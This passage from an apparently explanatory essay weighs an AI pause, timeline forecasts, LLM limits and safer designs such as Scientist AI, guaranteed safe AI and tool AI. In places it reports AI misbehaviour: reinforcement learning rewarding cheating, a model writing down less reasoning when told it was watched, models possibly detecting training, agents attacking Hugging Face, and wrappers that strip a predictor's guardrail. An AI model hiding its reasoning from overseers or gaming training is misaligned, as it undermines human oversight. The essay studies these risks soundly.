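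That history supports another of Bostrom's worries, that countries might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. The treaty ended in such a dispute, but it had first removed an entire class of missiles for decades. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot see a better algorithm, and a copied model fits on a few disks.

Enforcing a pause could also require a powerful system of control and make the world more totalitarian. At first, officials would need to watch only data centres, but enforcement would get harder the longer the pause lasted. If researchers double the efficiency of training every year, then after ten years a company could do with 10²² calculations what once took 10²⁵, so the legal threshold would have to fall about a thousandfold. A single high-end AI chip from 2023 could perform 10²² calculations in roughly ten months, so inspectors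 would have to track individual chips.

Governments could avoid that by restricting research on algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but they would then be policing what scientists study and publish. Plan A reduces the problem by ending after a decade. Even under much milder rules, critics worry about how to keep regulators in check. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Amodei, "you" had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Within a democracy, courts and time limits on the regulator's powers would partly address this. Nobody has explained what the equivalent would be for a regulator run jointly with China.

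Campaigning for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and make them compete harder. It could also discredit the people who gave warning if no pause happened and no catastrophe followed. A pause itself might cause a recession and leave people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could reduce. Proposals that let people keep using today's models would reduce some of this harm, because businesses could keep finding uses for them and defenders could keep using them against hackers and disease. The remaining harm counts against a pause, and how much it matters depends on how dangerous it would be to go on without one.

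### Whether to stop alone

If no agreement is in sight, a company that fears superintelligence has to decide whether to stop by itself. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a small part of Plan A and strongly supports it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. But he opposes a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters say companies and countries that take the danger seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and employees of AI companies should resign.

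According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the fallback, which he calls Plan C. He argues that Plan C would go better if the leading companies employed people who cared about alignment, and that the race would continue without those people if they all quit. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and thinks a very good version of Plan C would succeed at least 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion, thinks it is wild to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

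Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare for the failure of a global pause, but denies that every individual must therefore keep working. If everyone who cared about safety left, Plan C might well suffer, but a few public resignations could improve both plans by drawing attention to the danger. He also thinks it is wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it anyway.

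Some invented figures show why the two reach different conclusions. Suppose a global pause has a 20 percent chance of happening and would give humanity a 95 percent chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 75 percent if careful people stay at the companies and 65 percent if they leave. If they stay, the overall chance of survival is 79 percent. A mass resignation would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20 percent to about 47 percent to do as well. Now suppose that without a pause, the chance of survival is only 10 percent if careful people stay and 5 percent if they leave. The resignation would then have to raise the chance of a pause only to about 24 percent.

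So the dispute depends partly on how likely alignment is to succeed in a race, which Mowshowitz says he is very uncertain about. It also depends on whether leaving would change anyone's mind, which can't be settled by calculation.

Besides racing on or stopping for good, a company can pause and then resume if nobody follows, as Geoffrey Irving described. In an assurance game, pausing gives rivals a reason to believe that the company would keep an agreement, and if they don't follow, it has lost only part of its lead. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals would use the time to catch up. Anthropic has not made its delay conditional on what others do, but how other companies respond over the following months should give some evidence of which game they are playing.

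## Check how far the urgency rests on large language models

Companies and governments that fear losing the race to superintelligence are mostly scaling up large language models. If these models can't become superintelligent, superintelligence is further away than they think, and a developer using another method may build it first.

The method used to build superintelligence matters a great deal for when it arrives, because most people who expect it within a few years have extrapolated the recent progress of LLMs. The method also matters for the risk, though specialists disagree about which one is safer. It matters least for the benefits, since a cure works equally well whatever kind of machine finds it.

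### What the forecasters predict

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, gives some of the earliest dates. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

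Two organisations that collect forecasts give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and published its results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. By late July, between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each of its two main questions on AGI.

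| Who | When | What they predict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
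| Metaculus | July 2026 | A general AI system that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

The gap comes partly from different definitions of AGI. The institute's definition is demanding, and its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts consider about 80 percent likely. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. None of these forecasts is about superintelligence, though people often quote them as if they were.

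The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute predictions count AI built by any method, but the AI Futures Project's calculations start from what LLM-based systems are doing now. Its latest forecast relies mainly on METR's November report about Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

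Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4 percent. They extrapolated from there in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused about 80 percent of it, as METR guessed, AI's own contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.5 times.

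Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its founders called proprietary. Anthropic's staff told METR that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right and progress only doubled, something other than labour must be holding it back, perhaps the computing power needed for experiments. Alternatively, they may have overestimated how much the model helped them.

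The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 it pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast for the automation of coding earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's median shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a plan that works only if superintelligence arrives in 2027 needs a steadier forecast. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and advises people to prepare both for 2027 and for a longer wait.

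### How METR measures task length

Before November, the AI Futures Project relied heavily on another METR measurement, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability. A task's length is how long a human expert would take to do it, not how long the AI takes. METR has tested models on more than a hundred software tasks.

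For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simplified version is

p = 1 / (1 + T/H),

where T is the length of the task and H is the model's 50 percent horizon. If H is 16 hours, the model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks and 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks. These are close to METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. On this curve, the same model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand it two days' work and expect it back finished.

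The horizon grew very quickly, from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But METR's margin of error for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had guessed the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. In May, METR warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable.

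METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. The new tasks let METR measure longer work, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

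When AI reaches a horizon of one working year depends more on whether the current pace lasts than on exactly where the horizon stands now. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in 20 months, around the middle of 2028. If each takes seven months, the long-run pace that METR first reported, it would take until early 2030. If the true horizon today were only 8 hours, that would delay the date by only about eight months at the faster pace.

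The recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Companies could increase this kind of training quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but they can't keep multiplying it at that rate. AI that speeds up research could make up for the slowdown, as the AI Futures Project expects.

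It is also unclear how long a horizon fully automated coding would require. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to it. Four months earlier, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### Benchmarks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks were unlike most jobs. A computer scored the answers, the AI rarely had to deal with anyone else, and mistakes seldom had lasting consequences. METR had listed these limits itself, and its November update tested some of them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. The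 models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI is 80 percent reliable on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times those figures, respectively.

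A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only 18 months behind. But Naam finds that it is improving more slowly and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more mixed picture. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

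Both accounts can be right because they concern different levels of reliability. Agents improved quickly on the two-to-four-hour tasks, from about three successes for every ten failures to more than eight for every ten. But someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five can still trust it only with short tasks. AI researchers can benefit from an unreliable agent if they can check its work quickly and throw away the failures, but that works less well for a drug trial or a treaty.

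### The argument that LLMs will fall short

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, led AI research at Meta for years and left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

One of his arguments concerns errors that build up. An LLM writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. If every step has a chance e of going wrong and nothing corrects it, the chance of getting through n steps is

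(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model had a 1 percent chance of error per step, it would get through 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time, so it would almost never finish longer tasks.

The arithmetic is sound, but today's agents can notice mistakes. They run the code they have written, see that it fails and try again. If an agent caught and fixed 95 percent of its errors, the effective error rate would fall to 0.05 percent and it would get through 500 steps 78 percent of the time. The argument is still good where errors are hard to notice.

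LeCun also thinks that text leaves out too much of what people know about the world. A four-year-old knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, although nobody has explained it. He estimates that a child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The text used to train a large model contains about as much data, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it.

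A text predictor estimates the next word from the words so far. A world model predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A robot with a world model can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that best meets its goal. LeCun's designs predict a simplified description of the next state instead of every detail of the picture, since a robot reaching for a cup doesn't need to know how each leaf outside the window will move.

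LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 they used it to make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive after so little robot training, but moving objects is far simpler than scientific research. LeCun himself said in 2024 that it could take years, perhaps a decade, to get all the parts of his approach working.

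The difference between the two methods may be smaller than it sounds, because a text predictor can learn a world model if that helps it predict. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show that LLMs have an equally good model of a kitchen or an economy.

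Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems like those they trained on but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He wants developers to combine the networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post in his newsletter, he praises METR's care in assembling its tasks but rejects measuring difficulty by human time. People take minutes to multiply two long numbers, which a calculator does instantly, but they recognise a friend's face at once, which computers could not do well for decades.

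In the post, Marcus also mocked a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour. OpenAI's figure of 23 percent for March 2026 suggests he was right about the date. But the figure doubled over the next seven months, so his objection doesn't show that LLMs have reached a limit.

### Test the critics against 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of what LeCun and Marcus say LLMs lack. It is a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so players have to find out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but the best AI scored 0.5 percent at launch. The foundation reported scores of 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

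On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the program that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

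The 62.7 percent score is the better measure of how much the model can do by itself. The 99.9 percent score is more relevant to how soon LLM-based systems will be able to do a job, because companies can supply the surrounding software too. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that these systems can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. But every game has fixed rules and a clear way to win, so the score is more compatible with doubts about less tidy problems.

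The critics' description of LLMs has also become less accurate. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in late 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. A checker scores a model's attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. A pure text predictor writes what a typical programmer might write next, whereas a model trained this way tends to write code that passes the tests, even if no programmer would have written it. Many agents also look at images, search the web and see the results of their own actions.

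Large language models still begin as text predictors and produce their answers one piece at a time, but saying they only imitate text is misleading. The training that follows has a weakness, which is that it needs a way to check answers. Progress has been rapid in mathematics, where a computer can often do the checking. The best model solved about 5 percent of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath when they appeared in July 2025, and QbitAI reported that Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set in September 2026. METR found no comparable success where experts had to judge the quality of an idea. That finding gives some support to Marcus, who still disputed in September that Astra was AGI.

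By the end of 2026, the evidence had ruled out the claim that LLMs were about to stop improving, but it had not shown whether they could become superintelligent at everything. An LLM that is good enough at research with checkable results might help people invent whatever LLMs lack, so LLMs could bring superintelligence closer without becoming superintelligent themselves.

### If LLMs fall short

A reader who is unsure about both LLMs and urgency can work through the four combinations.

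| | Urgency accepted | Urgency rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs are enough** | LLMs are probably the earliest route. Move quickly until the risk is low enough to launch, unless a safer method would be ready soon enough. | Developers could build superintelligence soon, but nobody needs them to. Pacing is most useful here, if rivals agree to it. |
| **LLMs fall short** | Scaling up LLMs won't meet the need. Put money and talent into other methods and ordinary medicine. | People have time to choose a method, but should watch for one that arrives suddenly. |

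Suppose people expect an LLM-based superintelligence in 2030, but LLMs fall short and another method succeeds in 2045. At today's rate, about 930 million people would die in those 15 years. The need for a cure would be as great as before, but pausing LLM development would not cause any of those deaths through a delay in superintelligence, because LLMs would not have produced it.

Doubt about LLMs is not by itself a reason to pause or to carry on, because it reduces both sides of the earlier count of deaths by the same proportion. If LLMs have only a 50 percent chance of becoming superintelligent, the expected deaths from a one-year pause fall from 62 million to 31 million, and the expected deaths that each percentage point of safety would prevent fall from 82 million to 41 million. A pause therefore still has to remove about three-quarters of a percentage point of launch risk to be worthwhile.

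This simple version leaves out what LLMs can do without becoming superintelligent. They could help doctors, but also people who want to break into computers or design weapons, so governments would still have reasons to compete over them. A lead in LLMs would be less decisive, though, so losing the race would do less harm and waiting would be easier to justify. But neither side would know in advance that LLMs were going to fall short of superintelligence.

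People who think superintelligence must be built soon but doubt LLMs have the strongest reason to object to present spending, because they think the industry is putting most of its money into the wrong method. LeCun's criticism supports their objection if they are right about the urgency, but it doesn't support scaling up LLMs faster.

### Why a later method could be worse

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* that the failure of LLMs wouldn't necessarily give everybody more time to prepare. He doubts that LLMs will become superintelligent, but he expects somebody to discover a learning method more like the human brain's, which he thinks would be more dangerous.

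People invented agriculture, science and spacecraft using much the same brain, which suggests to Byrnes that a fairly simple, general way of learning lies behind all of them. He thinks that once researchers discover it, they may need very little further work to reach superintelligence. He guesses this would take between zero and 30 person-years of research from the point where the method first looks impressive. A team of 100 people could do 30 person-years of work in under four months.

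He also expects the new method to need far less computing power than LLMs do. Companies would then already own enough chips to run huge numbers of copies of the resulting AI, and governments prepared to inspect giant training runs might miss the smaller run that produced it. This is a severe form of the overhang problem, and a pause on large LLMs alone would not prevent it.

Byrnes thinks such a system would also be harder to align. LLMs learn much of their behaviour, including habits of cooperation and a dislike of cruelty, by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing rewards and making its own plans, so it would have no reason to copy human decency unless its designers built it in. He thinks nobody knows how to do that yet.

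The benefit of extra time would depend on whether today's safety research carries over to the new method. Suppose superintelligence starts with a 50 percent risk and the new method arrives in 15 years.

| How much safety work carries over | Risk when the new method arrives |
|---|---|
| All of it, so risk falls 10 percent a year | 10 percent |
| Some of it, so risk falls 5 percent a year | 23 percent |
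| None of it | 50 percent |

Byrnes's argument depends on a method nobody has found, and the history of LLMs gives some reason to doubt it. Engineers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and needed five years and vastly more computing power to build ChatGPT from it. The brain may also depend on many special-purpose parts that evolution took a long time to refine. If so, copying its general method would not be enough.

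The difference between the two methods is also shrinking as developers use more reinforcement learning. LLMs then depend less on imitation, so they may acquire the dangers that Byrnes expects from brain-like AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were not copying a typical employee. His argument supports safety research that would apply to more than one kind of machine, and rules that cover what a system can do as well as how much computing went into training it. It doesn't support hurrying LLMs, because he doesn't think they would reach superintelligence first.

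### Whether LLMs are a bad basis for safety

Others think LLMs are the method to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow these systems instead of designing them. The engineers understand the training process but not the billions of numbers it produces, so they can't inspect those numbers to find out what goals a model will have once it is far more capable than they are. This objection applies to any large neural network, including most world models, so replacing LLMs with another such network would not answer it.

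LeCun says that LLMs can't be made reliably safe because they don't plan their answers by predicting the consequences. He proposes instead a machine that would search for actions that achieve a stated goal while obeying built-in limits, such as never moving a knife quickly near a person. It could not choose a plan that it predicted would break those limits.

Byrnes has criticised this proposal. LeCun relies for safety on a planner that pursues an explicit goal, which is the feature Byrnes fears most. The designers would have to write goals and limits that kept their intended meaning when a superintelligence searched for ways to satisfy them, and Byrnes says LeCun has not explained how to do this. A ban on manipulating people is much harder to specify than a limit on knives.

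LLMs also have a practical advantage because they do part of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. A world model that plans in strings of numbers would be much harder to inspect. The advantage may not last, since Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when testers said someone was reading it. Anyone who wants to wait for a different method for safety reasons therefore needs to name the method and explain why people could control it better than an LLM.

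## Compare AI designed to be safer

Three main proposals aim to be safer than scaling up LLMs. Yoshua Bengio would build a machine that makes predictions but has no goals. David Dalrymple and others would let a machine act only if someone can prove that its actions are safe enough. Anthony Aguirre would let companies build powerful tools but not general-purpose agents (an agent is an AI that chooses its own actions to reach a goal). None of the three rules out using LLMs along the way.

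### Scientist AI

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues trace the danger to how developers train LLMs. A model that learns to continue human writing also learns to imitate human goals, such as staying alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever gets good results, which can include cheating. The researchers argue that people could lose control of an AI only if it had intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their proposed Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only way to act would be to answer questions with probabilities.

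Bengio's design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the evidence and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. These theories would be written in words or formulas, unlike LeCun's "world model", which is a network that predicts what happens next. The inference machine answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions.

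The system also separates facts from what people say about them. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, Scientist AI records that the company said so on a certain date. The system still treats the product's safety as an open question.

In an example with invented numbers, doctors ask whether a new heart drug will injure anyone's liver in its next trial. In the first trial, three of 100 patients had abnormal liver tests, and the manufacturer says the drug is safe. The system considers three explanations. Each extra bit of information needed to state an explanation halves its starting weight, so the simplest starts at 4 and the others at 2 and 1.

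| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of the trial result | Chance the manufacturer would say "safe" | Probability given the evidence | Chance of an injury in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is harmless and the abnormal tests were chance | 4 | 5% | 90% | 37.5% | 2% |
| It harms people with a certain gene | 2 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| It harms people who also take another medicine | 1 | 10% | 60% | 12.5% | 60% |

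Multiplying the first three numbers in each row gives 0.18, 0.24 and 0.06. Dividing each by their total, 0.48, gives the probabilities in the next column. The answer is the average of the last column, weighted by those probabilities:

0.375 × 2% + 0.5 × 90% + 0.125 × 60% ≈ 53%.

The manufacturer's claim that the drug is safe lowers Scientist AI's answer only from 61 to 53 percent, because Scientist AI takes into account that manufacturers often call unsafe drugs safe. A system that believed the claim would have answered 2 percent, and one that relied only on the most likely explanation would have answered 90 percent.

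The same calculation can guide research. The system might suggest checking whether the three patients share the gene, which would help distinguish between the explanations. People could also use the system as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions. If an agent proposed starting the next trial, and its operators had forbidden any action with more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, the guardrail would block it.

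Real questions have too many possible explanations to list, so a neural network has to estimate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred methods have been tried only on short theories in particular fields and have yet to be shown to scale up. The system could also miss the right explanation. If a contaminated batch caused the abnormal tests and none of the theories included it, the answer of 53 percent could be badly wrong.

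### Whether a predictor would stay a predictor

Training might give a predictor goals that nobody intended. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training would adjust the predictor only to fit a fixed set of data, never in response to what happened after people read its answers. Training would therefore not reward the predictor for influencing the world.

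They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor would have to understate the danger in many answers at once to cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster requires ten such answers, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong in the necessary way by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is one in 10 billion. But if a single flaw could cause all ten, the chance might be as high as 1 in 10. The proof assumes that coordinated errors are rare before training and that training doesn't favour them. Nobody has yet checked these assumptions on a full-scale system.

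The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse a working predictor. Bengio and Richardson's team also has no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, though they specify what that step must achieve.

Predictions can change the world even if the predictor has no goals. If a system predicts that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. If it predicts a 5 percent chance, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either prediction could turn out to be right, so accuracy alone can't decide between them. Bengio's 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and having a second copy estimate whether publishing that answer would do harm. This prevents the system from choosing between such predictions, but the first answer describes a world in which nobody received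 a warning.

A more practical objection is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent. A user asks what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, does it, reports the result and asks again. A short program could run this loop. Bengio and his co-authors describe this danger themselves. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block harmful questions and answers, but anyone who stole the model could remove that guardrail. They agree that technical measures can't solve this problem without laws and treaties.

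They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with companies that have far more money and computing power, or persuade those companies to build the guardrail themselves.

By late 2026, Scientist AI was still mainly a theory. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero would start with open-source models and scale up with help from governments or research institutions. In January, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the research had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the main components at scale. But none of the papers in LawZero's *Research* reports a trained Scientist AI. In one paper's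 experiment, ordinary language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The researchers suggest that a model might use similar clues to detect when it is in training.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can't show that a powerful AI is safe. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. As a comparison, the paper notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

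Their approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or that its chance of failing is below some limit, though the proof is reliable only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank, and opens or closes it once a minute.

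- **World model:** An open valve raises the water by at most 4 centimetres a minute, and a closed valve never raises it. The gauge is wrong by at most 2 centimetres.
- **Specification:** The water never rises above 100 centimetres, where the tank would overflow.
- **Verifier:** It proves that the tank is safe if the AI may open the valve only when the gauge reads 94 or less. The true level is then at most 96, so a minute later it is at most 100.

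The AI could be a huge neural network that nobody understands. It might fill the tank at odd times to use cheap electricity, but the proof would still hold, because a simple program would stop it from opening the valve when the reading is above 94. A big attraction of this approach is that nobody has to understand or trust the AI.

If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee over n steps falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula that LeCun applied to errors in LLMs.

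Suppose something the model leaves out, such as a valve sticking open, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each minute, or about once every ten weeks. The proof then guarantees only about a 0.5 percent chance of getting safely through the 525,600 minutes in a year. To guarantee 99 percent, such events would have to happen less than about once a century. The guarantee for a single day is 98.6 percent, and Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest approving an AI for a limited time and then checking it again. But 365 daily approvals carry the same total risk as one approval for the year unless inspectors find and fix faults between them.

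The specification can also miss what matters. An AI that never opened the valve would satisfy this one and leave everyone without water. Engineers could add a minimum level and a rule about cleanliness, but each rule covers only a problem somebody has thought of. A household robot would need a definition of harm that still worked when a clever machine searched for ways round it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, but point out that most other approaches to AI safety also require people to specify what they want, and that AI could help people find gaps in a specification.

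Engineers might be able to prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make any pathogen on a fixed list. They would find it much harder to prove that it will never make a dangerous new one, because that would require a model that predicts from a DNA sequence whether the result could cause disease, and biologists don't have such a model.

Even with a good world model and specification, the proof may be too large to find. If engineers measure the water to the nearest centimetre, a tank and its valve have about 200 possible states. Ten connected tanks have 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. Engineers can sometimes prove things about each part separately and combine the results. People are harder to include because nobody can predict them precisely. The world model can allow for a range of behaviour, but if a self-driving car had to be safe whatever other drivers did, it could never drive on the road.

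Dalrymple's team gives two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model at all. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible, so that regulators can challenge them. The second is that an AI must be able to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so good enough world models must be possible. The second reply is weaker, because an attacker has to find only one of the ways to succeed that a guarantee would have to cover.

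### The British programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was Dalrymple, who has since become much less worried about extinction. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

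One part of the programme would develop a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Another would hold a competition to choose and fund a single team to develop the AI, with a budget that DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists as £18 million. ARIA (2025) cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders had come to expect frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, and thought they would probably reject all the applicants.

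Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple, and ARIA said the programme would move towards practical uses, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. This could be very useful while AI agents keep breaking into computers, but it is a long way from proving that an AI scientist would be safe.

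The cancelled competition shows a problem with pausing AI until guaranteed safe AI is ready. The programme now depends on better general-purpose AI to write its proofs, and a pause would delay that AI. One possible solution is a narrow AI that works only on mathematics and computer science, which Dalrymple's team proposed in 2024.

### Tool AI

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments prevent AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in one field but has no autonomy. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a basic chatbot is general but acts only when instructed. Aguirre calls such systems tool AI and would let companies keep improving them.

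His main barrier is a limit on computing of 10²⁷ calculations to train any model and 10²⁰ a second to run one. A computer running at the second limit would take about four months to reach the first. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from any system that combined all three properties.

Computing power is only a rough measure of what Aguirre wants to prevent. A very large climate model could exceed the limit without being an agent. A general-purpose model below the limit could also become an agent if someone gave it a goal and access to the internet. Companies have already turned chatbots into agents by giving them software tools and further training. As with the threshold in the Sanders bill, governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

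### Whether agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection to tool AI in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools commercially and intellectually.

The commercial argument is that human checks hold AI back more as it gets faster. Suppose an AI takes one minute over each step of a job, and a person takes nine minutes to check it. The AI completes 60 steps an hour by itself but only six with checks. If it becomes ten times faster, it will complete 600 steps an hour by itself but still fewer than seven with checks.

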